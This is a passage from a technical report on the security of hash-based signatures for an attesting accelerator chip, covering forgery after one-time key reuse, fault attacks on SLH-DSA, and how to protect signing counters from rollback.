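| Chain | First report | Second report | Earlier position | Forged report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message, first digit | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Message, second digit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Checksum, first digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checksum, second digit | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The forged report has the digits 2 and 2 and a checksum of 2. All four positions lie at or after the ones the chip revealed. To produce a signature that the verifier cannot tell from a genuine one, the forger takes F(s₁) from the first signature and F(s₂) from the second, hashes each once, and copies the two checksum values.

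The checksum fails because it only protects against changes to a single signature. In this scheme, the message digits and the checksum always add up to 6, so a forger with one signature who moves a message chain forward must move a checksum chain back, which is infeasible. With two signatures, the forger can start from the earlier of the two positions on each chain. These are 1 and 1 for the message and 2 for the checksum, which add up to only 4, so the forger can move the message chains forward two steps without moving a checksum chain back.

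Of the 14 messages that the chip did not sign, the forger can sign three: (1, 3), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The checksum blocks the rest. The damage depends heavily on which two reports the chip signs. If the second report had been (2, 1), the forger could sign nothing new, but with (2, 0) the forger could sign ten new messages.

### How many tries a real forgery takes

In LMS and XMSS, the digits come from a hash of the report and a random value, so a forger can't choose them directly. The forger writes the false report, then tries random values until every digit lies at or after the revealed position. The number of tries this takes measures the remaining security.

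A forger can use a chain unless both revealed positions lie after the one the forger needs. For a chain with 16 positions, the chance of that is (0² + 1² + … + 15²) / 16³, or about 30%, so the chain is usable about 70% of the time. If the 67 chains of a 32-byte key were independent, all of them would be usable about once in 31 billion tries. Bruinderink and Hülsing estimated a forger's effort this way in 2016.

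The chains are not independent, because the message digits determine the checksum. *Oops, I did it again revisited; another look at reusing one-time signatures* (Fluhrer, 2023) shows why this matters, using a key that has signed only once. The only digest that fits a single signature is the one the chip signed, so a forger's chance is 1 in 2²⁵⁶ per try. Treating the checksum digits as random would put the chance at about 1 in 2⁶¹.

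Fluhrer instead counts the usable digests exactly. The checksum depends only on the sum of the message digits, so a program can take each possible sum and count the digit combinations that lie at or after the revealed positions. It then discards the sums whose checksum digits don't meet the same condition. Dividing the total number of digests by the number of usable ones gives the expected number of tries. He repeated this for many random message pairs.

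| Hash length | Bits per digit (w) | Tries, 2016 estimate | Fluhrer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes | 4 | 300,000 | higher on average |
| 24 bytes | 4 | 97 million | higher for almost all pairs |
| 32 bytes | 4 | 31 billion | higher on average; at least 2⁸⁰ for 1.4% of pairs |
| 24 bytes | 8 | 35,000 | higher for 99.3% of pairs |
| 32 bytes | 8 | 880,000 | higher for 99.8% of pairs; at most 2⁴⁰ for about 20% |

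Forgery is usually harder than the 2016 estimate because the forger needs both high message digits and a high checksum, and high message digits lower the checksum. But the difficulty varies between pairs of signatures. With 32-byte hashes and w = 4, the first checksum digit is nearly always 1 or 2. In about 68% of pairs, both signatures have the same first checksum digit, and forging is relatively hard. In the other 32%, the signature with the 2 usually has a small second checksum digit, which makes forging much easier.

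Both analyses imply that a one-time key is no longer safe once it has signed twice. *SLasH-DSA* (Boy, Purnal and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of about 158 billion SHA-256 hashes a second on one consumer graphics card. At one hash per try, 2⁴⁰ tries would take about seven seconds. Even the strongest parameter set has only a 1.4% chance of keeping the effort of a forgery above 2⁸⁰, and no designer should rely on that. The two-layer key suggested for the accelerator, with 24-byte hashes and w = 8, has the lowest estimate in the table.

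A forger may also have several reused keys to choose from. If a rollback makes the accelerator repeat an hour of heartbeats, 60 leaves will have each signed twice, and the forger can attack the weakest. With 32-byte hashes and w = 8, each reused leaf has a one-in-five chance of being forgeable in at most 2⁴⁰ tries, so at least one of the 60 almost certainly is.

Repeated rollbacks to the same point are worse, because the key then signs more than twice. *On Protecting SPHINCS+ Against Fault Attacks* (Genêt, 2023) extends the 2016 formula to this case. For 32-byte hashes and w = 4, the extended formula implies that an attacker needs about 260,000 tries after four signatures and about 320 after eight.

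### Forged reports and forged trees

If the reused key is a leaf that signs reports, the forger can put any content into a false report, including a current timestamp. The forger must run a separate search for each false report, and all of them carry the position of the reused leaf. A verifier that checks only the signature will accept them, but one that also checks that the position advances can reject them.

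A reused key in the upper layer gives the forger more than one in the lower layer. Each top-tree key in the accelerator's two-layer design signs the root of a lower tree with 1,024 leaves, so the forger needs a lower tree whose root fits the two signatures. Building a complete tree for every try would be slow. Fluhrer describes a faster method, in which the forger builds only the left half of the tree, then combines its top node with arbitrary values for the right half until the resulting root fits.

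One successful search gives the forger 512 leaves whose secrets they know. They can then sign eight and a half hours of heartbeats, each with its own position, without searching again.

Upper-layer keys sign less often, about once every 17 hours in this design, so a short rollback usually won't span one of their signatures. They sign twice if the chip returns to an old counter and then builds the lower tree from new random secrets. Signing the same lower root again with a new random value has the same effect. The chip can avoid re-signing the same root by storing the first signature on it and sending that copy every time.

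### How a chip comes to reuse a key

Reuse can begin with an ordinary fault or a routine maintenance step:

- Power fails after the chip has released a signature but before it has written the new counter value to permanent memory. When it restarts, the chip reads the old value and signs the next heartbeat with the same leaf. A crash can do the same, as can a write that was still in a cache.
- An operator restores a backup or snapshot that includes the counter. If the snapshot is a day old, the accelerator can reuse 1,440 leaves.
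- Someone clones a virtual machine that holds the key. Both copies continue from the same leaf, so each repeats the positions the other uses.
- Two signers share a key without coordinating. One process might send heartbeats while another answers requests, each with its own copy of the counter.
- The chip retries a report without advancing the counter. Even if the text is identical, a new random value produces a different digest, and the leaf signs two different things.

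In *State Management for Hash-Based Signatures*, McGrew, Kampanakis and colleagues call the first case a synchronization failure, because the counter in permanent memory lags behind the one in working memory. They treat cloning separately, since a perfectly synchronized counter does not prevent it. They consider cloning a significant risk on general-purpose systems but say it may not be a concern on a system dedicated to signing.

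For an attesting chip, dedicated hardware removes the risk from virtual machines only if both the key and the counter stay inside it. The owner of the building could still cause key reuse deliberately, because they control the power supply and can record every signature that leaves the chip. A gap of a few milliseconds between signing and saving the new counter value would rarely matter in normal operation, but a patient owner could keep cutting the power until one cut fell within it. Closing this gap is part of the counter's design.

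### Hardware faults in SLH-DSA

SLH-DSA has no counter to roll back, but its internal one-time keys are safe only if each one always signs the same value. The chip recomputes that value for every signature, and a hardware fault during the computation can change it. If the fault changes the root of a lower tree, the one-time key above it signs the wrong root. An attacker who also has a correct signature from that key can use the two signatures to substitute a tree of their own.

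*Practical Fault Injection Attacks on SPHINCS* (Genêt, Kannwischer and colleagues, 2018) reports the first practical attack of this kind, against SPHINCS, the predecessor of SPHINCS+. Genêt later found that a single random bit flip almost anywhere in the signing procedure is likely to weaken the key sharply. Overheating or an unstable supply voltage can cause such a flip without an attacker.

Checking each signature before releasing it catches few of these faults. Rebuilding a tree mostly involves computing leaves other than the one in use, and a fault there puts a wrong value into the authentication path. The verifier uses the same wrong value, arrives at the same wrong root, and finds that the signature on that root is valid. For a 512-leaf tree below the top layer, Genêt's counts imply that more than 99% of random faults produce a signature that still verifies.

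Boy and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause suitable faults with software alone. They used Rowhammer, a weakness of ordinary memory chips in which intensive access to some rows flips bits in neighbouring ones. They attacked the SLH-DSA code in OpenSSL 3.5.1, a widely used cryptographic library, on a desktop computer with DDR4 memory. The attacker could run an unprivileged program on the same processor core as the signer.

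They tested all 12 parameter sets, with and without fresh randomness in each signature, and completed forgeries in three of the 24 combinations:

| Parameter set | Signing mode | Time causing faults | Computation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAKE-128f | deterministic | 1 hour | 151 seconds |
| SHA2-128s | randomized | 8 hours | 63 minutes |
| SHAKE-192f | randomized | 8 hours | 24 minutes |

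The number in each name is the hash length in bits, and "s" and "f" stand for small signatures and fast signing. Boy and colleagues conclude that the attack works at all of NIST's security levels, but they completed no forgery with 256-bit hashes. They estimate that the attack would take about 2⁴⁴ to 2⁵⁴ hashes for those sets. At the graphics-card rate they cite for SHA-256, 2⁵⁴ hashes would take about 32 hours, so the lack of a completed forgery is weak evidence that those sets resist the attack.

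A signing processor that keeps its working data in its own on-chip memory would avoid Rowhammer, which affects external DRAM. It would still need protection from faults that an owner with physical access can cause by disturbing its voltage or clock. OpenSSL's security team told Boy and colleagues that fault attacks are outside its threat model, so that protection would have to come from elsewhere.

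Randomized signing makes attacks harder because repeated requests for the same message no longer follow the same path through the trees. It does not stop them, since many different signatures still use the few keys near the top. Error-correcting memory corrects some bit flips, but researchers have found ways to bypass it.

Genêt recommends redundancy: repeating the computation and comparing the results. Boy and colleagues also consider this the best current protection. It roughly doubles the signing time of a scheme that is already slow. Running the two computations in parallel takes more chip area instead of more time, a trade-off that *Impeccable Keccak* addresses for the hash function behind SHAKE.

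The chip can also store the internal signatures instead of recomputing them. Genêt found that this barely helps SLH-DSA, because the hypertree has far too many keys for any cache to hold and an attacker can wait for one that is missing. Azouaoui, Schneider and Verbakel (2026), in *A Scalable Fault Countermeasure for SLH-DSA*, are more optimistic about a compressed cache that can detect faults with high probability. They report that it outperforms an ordinary cache when less than about 256 kilobytes is available, which makes it relevant to small security processors. For a chip in a hostile building, redundancy remains the safer main defense, and a cache can supplement it.

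Faults can affect stateful schemes too. Wagner, Schink and colleagues (2025) attacked XMSS on a standard microcontroller and found that both signing and verification were vulnerable. Storing internal signatures works much better for stateful schemes because the signer uses its trees in order. The accelerator needs only the signature on the current lower root, and can send the same copy with all 1,024 heartbeats from that tree.

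### Detecting a repeated leaf

Each LMS or XMSS signature contains its leaf position, so a verifier that receives all of a chip's signatures can detect reuse by looking for repeated positions, as Wiggers and colleagues point out. For a key with 2²⁵ leaves, recording which leaves have been used takes about 4 megabytes per chip, at one bit per leaf.

If the chip resends a stored signature after a network failure, the verifier receives an identical copy, which is harmless. A different signature from the same leaf means that the chip has reused the key or that someone has already forged a report. To tell these cases apart, the verifier can keep a 32-byte hash of each signature, which takes 84 megabytes per accelerator over five years.

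With a layered key, the verifier should also check the upper positions. Each top-tree key appears in 1,024 consecutive heartbeats, always with the same lower root. A second root under that key is evidence of reuse or a forged tree. The accelerator fills 2,567 lower trees in five years, so the verifier can store all their 24-byte roots in about 62 kilobytes.

A similar check can catch some faults in SLH-DSA. In the arrangement with seven layers of 512-leaf trees, the verifier could store the 512 roots that the top tree signs and raise an alarm if one changes.

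After one leaf signs twice, reports signed with other leaves remain good evidence, because each leaf has its own secrets. But a rollback the verifier notices at one leaf may have affected many others, so the cautious response is to stop accepting new signatures from the key and investigate.

The check covers only signatures that the verifier receives. Suppose the accelerator sends heartbeats to a regulator and answers requests from its owner. After a rollback, it may sign a reply to the owner with a leaf that it already used for a heartbeat. The regulator and the owner's system each see that leaf only once, so neither detects the reuse. If several verifiers share a log of all signatures, they can find such repeats. Wiggers and colleagues mention Certificate Transparency, the public record of website certificates, as an existing example of such a log.

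A shared log fails to detect key reuse if the owner controls the chip's network connection and withholds both genuine signatures. The owner can forge a third report from them and send only that one, so its position appears in the log once, in the expected order. The forgery has to be ready before the heartbeat is overdue, but for many pairs of signatures a few seconds on a graphics card would be enough. Checking positions in the log therefore helps against accidents and careless attackers, but protecting against the owner requires a counter that the owner cannot roll back.

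### Nonce reuse in ECDSA

ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature in many current devices, has a comparable weakness. The signer needs a new secret number, also called a nonce, for every signature. Unlike the nonce in an attestation request, nobody else may learn it. Let k be this number, d the private key, z the hash of the message and r a public value computed from k. The second part of the signature is

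s = (z + r × d) / k

with all arithmetic modulo a fixed prime. If the signer uses the same k for two messages, both signatures contain the same r, which makes the repeat visible. An attacker can then compute

k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂) and d = (s₁ × k − z₁) / r.

This takes almost no work and reveals the whole private key, so the attacker can sign anything from then on. Reusing an LMS or XMSS leaf does less damage. The forger has to search for a usable digest, learns nothing about the other leaves, and can forge only at the position of the reused key.

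Avoiding reuse is much easier with ECDSA. A signer that picks k at random from about 2²⁵⁶ values will practically never repeat one, and a signer that derives k from the private key and the message needs no random number generator. Neither has to keep a record of earlier signatures, so a power failure or a restored backup normally does no harm. Cloning is a partial exception. McGrew and colleagues warn that copying a running virtual machine can also copy the state of its random number generator, with catastrophic results for DSA, the older scheme on which ECDSA is based.

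## Keeping the counter correct inside a chip

An LMS or XMSS signer must keep track of the position of its next unused leaf. This number isn't secret, since every signature contains it, but it must be correct after every power cut, crash and repair, including any that the building's owner causes on purpose. The chip therefore needs a safe order of steps for each signature and a memory that nobody can reset to an earlier state and that can withstand five years of writes.

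### The order of operations

In SP 800-208, its rules for LMS and XMSS, NIST requires a signing module to store the increased leaf position in permanent memory before it releases a signature or accepts another request. For one heartbeat, a safe sequence is:

1. The chip reads the counter, say 5,000, and takes leaf 5,000 for the new report.
2. It writes 5,001 to permanent memory.
3. It reads the value back from that memory and checks that it is 5,001.
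4. It signs the report with leaf 5,000.
5. It releases the signature.

If the power fails before the write is complete, the chip restarts at 5,000, and that leaf is still safe to use because it has signed nothing. If the power fails later, the chip restarts at 5,001, and leaf 5,000 has signed one report or none, so an interruption wastes at most one leaf.

SP 800-208 also allows the chip to sign first, provided the signature stays inside the chip until the counter write is complete. ETSI's *State management for stateful authentication mechanisms* (2021), a guide from a European standards body, mentions both orders. Writing first has the advantage that no signature exists to leak before the counter has advanced.

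The third step is easy to overlook because operating systems often hold new data in a cache and write it to permanent memory later, and storage devices may have caches of their own. A power cut can therefore erase a write that appeared complete. McGrew and colleagues list commands that force data through each cache, and they consider reading the value back from the memory itself the secure way to confirm the write. A small signing processor that writes straight to its own memory avoids most of these layers.

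In RFC 10033, published in September 2026, Wiggers and colleagues say that any system managing the state should have four properties, which database designers know as ACID:

- Atomicity: an update takes effect completely or not at all. A power cut during a write could otherwise leave a number that is neither 5,000 nor 5,001. The chip can keep two copies with checksums and always overwrite the older one.
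- Consistency: the counter takes only valid values, and its parts agree. In a two-layer key, the lower position has to refer to the lower tree that the upper key signed last.
- Isolation: simultaneous operations cannot take the same leaf. If one program sends heartbeats and another answers requests, both have to go through a single queue.
- Durability: a confirmed update survives crashes and power cuts.

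Databases with these properties usually undo an update when a later step fails, but a signing chip must never undo an update to its counter. If signing fails or the network loses the report, leaf 5,000 still counts as used, although the chip can resend a signature it has already made.

Many signers also store tree nodes to speed up signing. For an XMSS tree with 2¹⁶ leaves, McGrew and colleagues put these nodes at up to 1,664 bytes, compared with 4 bytes for the leaf position. ETSI notes that outdated nodes can make signatures fail verification. They don't cause the chip to reuse a one-time key, so it can keep only the position in permanent storage and recompute the nodes after a restart. But the chip can't regenerate the signature on a lower tree's root, because SP 800-208 allows it to make that signature only once. If the chip loses the signature, it has to abandon the lower tree and use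 the next key in the upper tree to sign the root of a new one.

### Memory for the counter

ETSI warns that frequent rewriting wears out memory and advises designers to check that their hardware can support it, but gives no figures. The flash figures below are typical values. Endurance varies between products, so a designer should replace them with the figures for the chosen part.

| Memory | Updates available | Ways to set it back |
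|---|---|---|
| Fuses on the chip | one per fuse | none in practice |
| Flash on the chip | about 10,000 to 100,000 erases per block | faulty or malicious firmware, or opening the package |
| Separate flash chip | about the same | copying the contents and restoring them later |
| TPM counter | varies; *AMORT-V1* assumes 500,000 writes | replacing the TPM or tampering with its connection |

A fuse is a bit that the chip can change only once. A counter made of fuses advances when the chip blows the next one, so 4,096 fuses allow 4,096 steps. That is far too few for one step per heartbeat, but enough for one step every eleven hours over five years.

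Erasing wears out flash, and each erase clears a whole block. The chip can make many updates per erase by appending each new counter value after the last instead of overwriting it. A 4-kilobyte block holds 512 entries of 8 bytes, so 10,000 erases allow about 5 million updates. The chip needs a second block to hold the current value while it erases the first. Even modest on-chip flash can therefore record all 2,628,000 heartbeats individually.

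A separate flash chip lasts as long, but the owner can copy its contents, let the accelerator run for a day and then restore the copy. Encryption does not prevent this, because the old copy still decrypts correctly. ETSI makes the same point about encrypted backups. An ordinary flash chip outside the package is therefore unsuitable for the counter if the owner might be an attacker. Some memory chips have a replay-protected area that counts writes and authenticates them with a shared key.

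A TPM (trusted platform module) is a small security chip found in many PCs and servers. Its commands can increase a counter but not lower it, so restoring an old disk image does not change the counter. When the TPM is a separate part on the circuit board, the accelerator must check that each reply is fresh and comes from the same TPM. It can use a shared key and a new nonce for each reading to do this.

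### Reserving leaves in blocks

McGrew and colleagues propose state reservation, which lets a chip avoid writing to permanent memory for every signature. The chip marks a block of leaves as used before signing with any of them, then counts through the block in working memory. If the power fails, it loses the count and abandons the rest of the block, which wastes leaves but doesn't reuse any.

Let N be the number of signatures, W the number of permitted writes and R the number of leaves in a block. Signing N times takes N/R writes, and this must not exceed W, so

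R ≥ N / W.

If the chip restarts B times, it wastes at most B × R leaves. Each restart also causes at most one extra write, so a more exact condition is R ≥ N / (W − B).

The accelerator is limited to 500,000 writes, and 2,628,000 / 500,000 = 5.3, so R must be at least 6. One restart a week, or 260 in five years, does not change this minimum. Covering the 3,370,275 signatures estimated earlier, including the reserve, raises it to 7.

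| Block size | Writes for five years of heartbeats | Most leaves lost in 260 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,628,000 | 260 |
| 6 | 438,000 | 1,560 |
| 64 | 41,063 | 16,640 |
| 1,024 | 2,567 | 266,240 |

The minimum block size allows little room for error, and larger blocks use up few extra leaves. A key with 2²⁵ leaves has about 31 million more than the heartbeats need, which is more than enough for the accelerator to use blocks of 64. That size also divides evenly into a lower tree of 1,024 leaves, as McGrew and colleagues recommend, so that no block crosses from one tree into the next.

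Reservation becomes simpler if the chip has a monotonic counter, one that can only increase. NIST suggests using such a counter's value to choose the one-time key. With blocks of R leaves, the chip increases the counter at every start and reads its new value c. It then signs with leaves c × R, c × R + 1 and so on, keeping only the position within the block in working memory. When the block is used up, it increases the counter again. The chip stores no separate record of used leaves, so an attacker has no old record to restore.

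An owner can still wear the memory out by restarting the chip. With blocks of 64, the heartbeats leave about 459,000 of the 500,000 writes for restarts, enough for about 319 days at one restart a minute. The verifier would detect this much sooner, because the leaf position would jump by up to 64 each time. The protocol should define how many restarts are acceptable, as *AMORT-V1* does with an error for devices that restart too often.

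### What the rollback and write tests found

Reservation protects against accidental power loss but does not by itself stop a rollback. If someone restores yesterday's record, blocks that the chip has since used appear free again. *AMORT-V1* includes an experiment in which five Raspberry Pi computers each went through 30 rollbacks per recovery method, with blocks of 64 numbers.

Without a hardware counter, the devices reissued 19,200 numbers in 150 trials, or 128 (two full blocks) per trial. With a TPM counter, they detected the old state in all 150 trials and reissued none. A restart took 10.39 milliseconds with the TPM and 1.40 milliseconds without it, a negligible difference for a device that reports once a minute.

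The design signs with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA, so the experiment protected the sequence numbers of reports rather than one-time keys. The same arithmetic applies to leaf positions, where each reissued number could have caused a one-time key to sign twice. The result supports using a hardware counter to guard against restored files, but it provides little evidence about an owner who physically tampers with the hardware, because the TPM was a separate chip and the design's threat model excludes physical key extraction.

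*AMORT-V1* also calculates the block size, R, needed for one report a second over ten years. That makes 315,360,000 reports, so with a limit of 500,000 writes, R must be at least 631. The write limit is an assumption, not a value from a datasheet. At the same rate, the block size of 64 used in the trials would reach the limit in about a year.

Writing also takes time. On one of the Raspberry Pis, a durable write of 4 kilobytes took a median of 4.24 milliseconds, and 1% of writes took longer than 7.37 milliseconds. A complete reservation with the TPM took 15.77 milliseconds, or about a quarter of a millisecond per report in a block of 64. *AMORT-V1* cites an earlier study by the same group, which found that saving the state before each signature limited a stateful signer to 217 operations a second.

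For heartbeats, write endurance is a much tighter limit than write speed. Spreading 500,000 writes over five years allows one every 315 seconds, while the measured speed allows 217 every second. A signer writing at full speed would use up the 500,000 writes in 38 minutes. Even at one heartbeat a minute, writing once per signature would use them up in 347 days. A chip's own memory will have different write times from a Raspberry Pi's storage, but at this reporting rate speed would become the limit only if each write took many seconds.

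Speed matters if the chip must answer hundreds of requests a second. Reservation relaxes the speed and endurance limits by the same factor, R. Appending values in flash relaxes only the endurance limit, so a chip that must handle bursts of requests should reserve values in blocks even if its memory could survive a write per signature.

### A permanent upper tree with short-lived lower trees

A layered key already divides its signatures into blocks, one for each lower tree. McGrew and colleagues suggest keeping the upper tree's key and counter in permanent memory and each lower tree's key only in working memory. A restart erases the current lower tree, so the chip builds another from new random secrets and signs its root with the next one-time key in the upper tree.

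With heights 15 and 10, the accelerator writes to permanent memory once per 1,024 heartbeats, or 2,567 times in five years, plus once for each restart. Fuses can record this many writes. A bank of 4,096 fuses would leave 1,529 for restarts, about six a week. But an owner who restarted the chip once a minute would use up the spare fuses in about 25 hours. A chip with a hostile owner therefore needs a larger bank or a different kind of monotonic counter.

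The main drawback is a delay after each restart. A slow processor needs about nine seconds to build a lower tree, which can make the first heartbeat late. McGrew and colleagues allow a signer to prepare lower trees in advance and store them, as long as it erases each stored key from permanent memory before using that key. The accelerator could keep one spare tree this way, provided nobody outside the chip can restore the erased copy.

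They conjecture that an upper tree with 2²⁰ leaves gives enough restarts for general-purpose software. They calculate that it would last over a century at one restart an hour, or nearly two years at one a second. The latter rate should be one a minute, because 2²⁰ seconds is only 12 days. The accelerator's upper tree, with 2¹⁵ leaves, would last 3.7 years with hourly restarts, which is ample for normal operation.

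This arrangement makes the upper counter especially valuable to an attacker, because after a rollback the same upper key signs two different lower roots. The chip rarely writes to this counter, so the designer can put it in the best-protected memory available, even if that memory is slow or wears out quickly.

McGrew and colleagues also describe a hybrid in which a stateless scheme signs the lower roots, so the chip has no permanent counter to protect. It still has to limit restarts if the stateless key has a signature limit, and the signature on each lower tree's root is much larger. The hybrid suits a chip that has enough working memory for a lower tree but no trustworthy permanent memory.

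### Leaves assigned by time or report number

Giving each period its own one-time keys can replace the counter as well as limit the signing rate. If 2²⁵ leaves are divided among the 2,628,000 minutes in five years, each minute gets 12, one for the heartbeat and eleven for retries and requests. After a restart, the chip waits for the next minute before signing, so it doesn't need to know how many leaves it has already used in the current one. The wait here lasts at most about a minute, although Wiggers and colleagues warn that such waits can cause significant downtime.

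The method also lets the verifier calculate the valid leaves from the time and reject all others. If the owner turns the clock back and makes the chip reuse a leaf from an hour ago, the verifier would reject any resulting forgery because its leaf position belongs to a minute whose deadline has passed.

The clock has to be as trustworthy as the counter it replaces. If the owner can move it forward and then back, the chip will sign twice with leaves assigned to a future minute, giving the owner time to prepare a forgery before that minute arrives. Cutting the power may stop or reset the clock. The chip could fetch the time from a trusted server, but the owner could replay an old answer unless the chip includes a fresh nonce in its request. Saving the latest minute in permanent memory would also stop the clock from going back, but then the chip has a permanent counter again.

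A clock that jumps ahead wastes leaves. A one-year jump skips 525,600 minutes' worth, and the chip must not go back to leaves it may have used. Wiggers and colleagues suggest that signers may need two clocks: one that only moves forward and determines which leaves to use, and another that supplies the timestamps and can be corrected by the operator. Even then, the chip has to count its signatures within each minute and wait for the next minute if it runs out of leaves.

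For heartbeats, time slots are therefore more useful as a check on the counter than as a replacement for it. The chip can choose its leaves with a hardware counter and refuse to sign if the counter does not match the current minute.

Assigning leaves by version number can work for software releases, because the publisher already tracks version numbers outside the signer. Assigning them by report number is less useful for an attesting chip, which would have to store the report number in the same memory as the leaf counter. If the verifier supplied the number instead, a fault or a malicious request could make the chip sign two reports with the same leaf.

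### Splitting a tree and using several keys

Wiggers and colleagues also describe sectorization, which divides one tree into parts with independent secret seeds. A tree with 2²⁵ leaves could have two sectors of 2²⁴, one for heartbeats and one for requests. Each program could then keep its own counter, and a flood of requests could not use up the heartbeat leaves. All signatures verify under the same public key and stay the same length, because a sector's root is a node inside the larger tree. Each sector must store the nodes that connect its root to the top, which is a single hash when there are two sectors.

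Several chips can share a tree in the same way. In a server with eight accelerators, each could use a sector of 2²² leaves, enough for its 3,370,275 signatures, and the verifier would need only one public key. But replacing a failed accelerator is difficult, because the shared root already fixes all eight sectors. The signer also has to compute every leaf before it can publish the root, so key generation is slower than with a layered key. Sectors work well for separating uses within a chip, but they don't prevent a rollback, so each one still needs a protected counter.

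For a group of chips, a layered key spread across several devices is easier to repair. NIST describes a version in which one module holds the top tree and signs the roots of lower trees held by other modules. A server's management controller could hold the top tree, and a replacement accelerator would get a new lower tree. But signatures are longer, and no new lower tree can join if the top module fails. The top module also has to check that each root comes from a genuine accelerator, since anyone who gets a false root signed can then sign reports.

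Spare keys can replace an exhausted key, and they also help after a suspected rollback. The verifier permanently rejects the key whose counter is in doubt and accepts the next one. The spares need separate counters, because a single rollback could otherwise affect them all. By ETSI's formula, a layered LMS public key takes 28 bytes plus the length of one hash, or 52 bytes with 24-byte hashes. Five spare keys for each of 100,000 accelerators would therefore take 26 megabytes, which a central verifier can easily store.

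Key rotation can reduce the number of permanent writes. If the attestation key exists only in working memory, a restart destroys it along with its counter, and the chip writes to permanent memory only when the device key signs a certificate for a new attestation key. This is similar to using short-lived lower trees, except that the verifier handles a certificate instead of a longer signature. The device key's counter still needs protection from rollback.

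Wiggers and colleagues advise against a variant in which the last leaf of each tree signs the next tree and the verifier follows the growing chain. Signatures get longer with each new tree, and the same key is used to sign both ordinary messages and new signing keys. If an expiring attestation key is used to sign its successor, the verifier should instead store the new public key and check later signatures against it directly.

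### Hardware rules, repair and replacement

SP 800-208 allows LMS and XMSS signing only in hardware modules validated to Level 3 or higher for physical security under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. NIST also requires an operating environment that users cannot freely modify, forbids any mode that bypasses the cryptography, and requires the source of randomness to be inside the module. A module that can sign must also generate its own keys and never export private key material. ETSI points out that a Level 2 module does not qualify, even if its operating environment is limited.

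An entire accelerator that runs customers' programs is unlikely to meet these rules. A separate signing processor inside it, with its own firmware and memory, is more likely to. Designers who don't need US government validation can depart from the rules, but they have good reason to follow the physical ones if the attesting chip will be in its owner's building.

SP 800-208 requires the module to store the incremented counter before releasing each signature. ETSI reported in 2021 that state reservation seemed to violate the letter of this rule, but that NIST considered it consistent with the rule's intention and planned to work with validation laboratories to permit it. A manufacturer should settle this with its laboratory before fixing the design. The same question applies to short-lived lower trees, because their positions are never stored in permanent memory.

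The export ban has caused more trouble for organisations that sign firmware. PQShield, the cryptography company that employs RFC 10033's lead author, says in *Deploying hash-based signatures with IETF guidance* that the ban effectively prevents traditional backups. In *Update on SP 800-208*, Moody (2024) announced that NIST planned a revision that would allow export with safeguards. Nearly two years later, RFC 10033 still cites the 2020 edition of SP 800-208 and its ban.

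An attesting chip loses little from the ban, because its key should identify one physical device. If an accelerator fails, its key can be lost with it, and the replacement should generate its own. The backup methods in RFC 10033, which export the seeds of unused lower trees, are therefore a poor fit. Wiggers and colleagues also worry about keys that must last 10 to 20 years in modules expected to last only 5 to 10, but a five-year attestation key doesn't have to outlive its hardware.

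If a technician replaces or resets any part that holds the key or the counter, the chip must not use the old key again. A new TPM might start its counter at a low value, and a refurbished board might come with an old copy of the flash contents. The chip should generate a new key, and the verifier should revoke the old one and record the last position it saw. NIST leaves revocation procedures outside SP 800-208, but says that they are arguably even more important for stateful schemes than for others, and that they are hard to carry out quickly and reliably.

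Factory testing can also cause leaf reuse. If the chip signs during testing and the test equipment then resets the counter, the chip will reuse those leaves after it ships. The manufacturer should test with a temporary key, then generate the permanent key with a counter that no test command can lower.

### Whether to keep a counter at all

Much of the published advice favours avoiding this work. RFC 10033 generally prefers stateless schemes, and PQShield recommends them where possible. Ericsson's *Comments on SP 800-230 IPD (Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets)* (2026) asks NIST for a general recommendation to use them, arguing that the state and the ban on exporting keys give users too many opportunities to harm themselves. NIST's project page, *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures*, describes stateful schemes as unsuitable for general use.

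In replies to Moody, Simo Sorce of Red Hat asked why anyone should make LMS easier to use now that SLH-DSA is a standard. Jeff Andersen answered that CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's list of approved algorithms, does not allow stateless hash-based signatures. This gives firmware signers a practical reason to use LMS, but the reason is weaker for attesting chips because, as Wiggers and colleagues note, the list allows LMS and XMSS for specific purposes such as signing firmware and software. A manufacturer selling to national security customers should find out whether those customers would accept LMS for attestation. Sorce pointed out that the list also allows ML-DSA.

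ETSI advises against stateful schemes where signing is frequent, giving the example of a web server that signs for every new connection. Such a server may face unpredictable bursts and share its key with other machines. A chip that signs one heartbeat a minute is a much easier case because the total number of signatures is known, only one device signs, and there is ample time to save the counter. But ETSI also advises against these schemes where the signer lacks adequate protection from faults, tampering and unauthorised access, and that warning applies directly to a chip in its owner's building.

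RFC 10033 still allows stateful schemes in tightly controlled hardware, and McGrew and colleagues agree that dedicated cryptographic hardware can use them safely. An accelerator could qualify if a signing processor in a sealed package holds both the key and a monotonic counter. With short-lived lower trees and weekly restarts, it would need fewer than 3,000 permanent writes in five years, and the owner would have to defeat the package's physical protection to reverse one. If the counter must be in a separate flash chip without replay protection, the owner can set it back by restoring an earlier copy of the chip's contents. A stateless scheme is then the better choice, despite its larger signatures and slower signing.

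## Signing without a counter: the size and speed of SLH-DSA

A chip that signs with SLH-DSA has no counter to protect, and a flood of requests cannot exhaust its key. NIST designed every parameter set in FIPS 205 for up to 2⁶⁴ signatures, which would last 58 years at ten billion a second. But even the smallest signature in the standard is 7,856 bytes long and takes over two million hash calls to compute. A faster version needs about a twentieth of the hashing, but its signatures are more than twice as long.

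### The parts of a signature

The parameter set with the smallest signatures is SLH-DSA-128s, which uses 16-byte hashes. To sign a heartbeat with it, the chip works through these steps:

1. It hashes the heartbeat with a secret value and a fresh random number. The 16-byte result, called the randomizer, is the first part of the signature.
2. It hashes the randomizer, its public key and the heartbeat into a digest. Of the digest's bits, 54 select a tree in the bottom layer of the hypertree, 9 select one of that tree's 512 leaves, and 168 are left for the few-time key at that leaf to sign.
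3. The few-time key has 14 trees with 4,096 leaves each, so each tree takes 12 bits of the digest and adds one secret value and a path of 12 hashes to the signature. The chip hashes the 14 roots together to get the few-time public key.
4. The one-time key at the selected leaf of the hypertree signs this few-time public key. A 16-byte value has 32 base-16 digits and the checksum adds 3, so this takes 35 chain values, followed by an authentication path of 9 hashes.
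5. Each of the six layers above adds a signature of the same form on the root of the tree below. The root of the single top tree is part of the public key.

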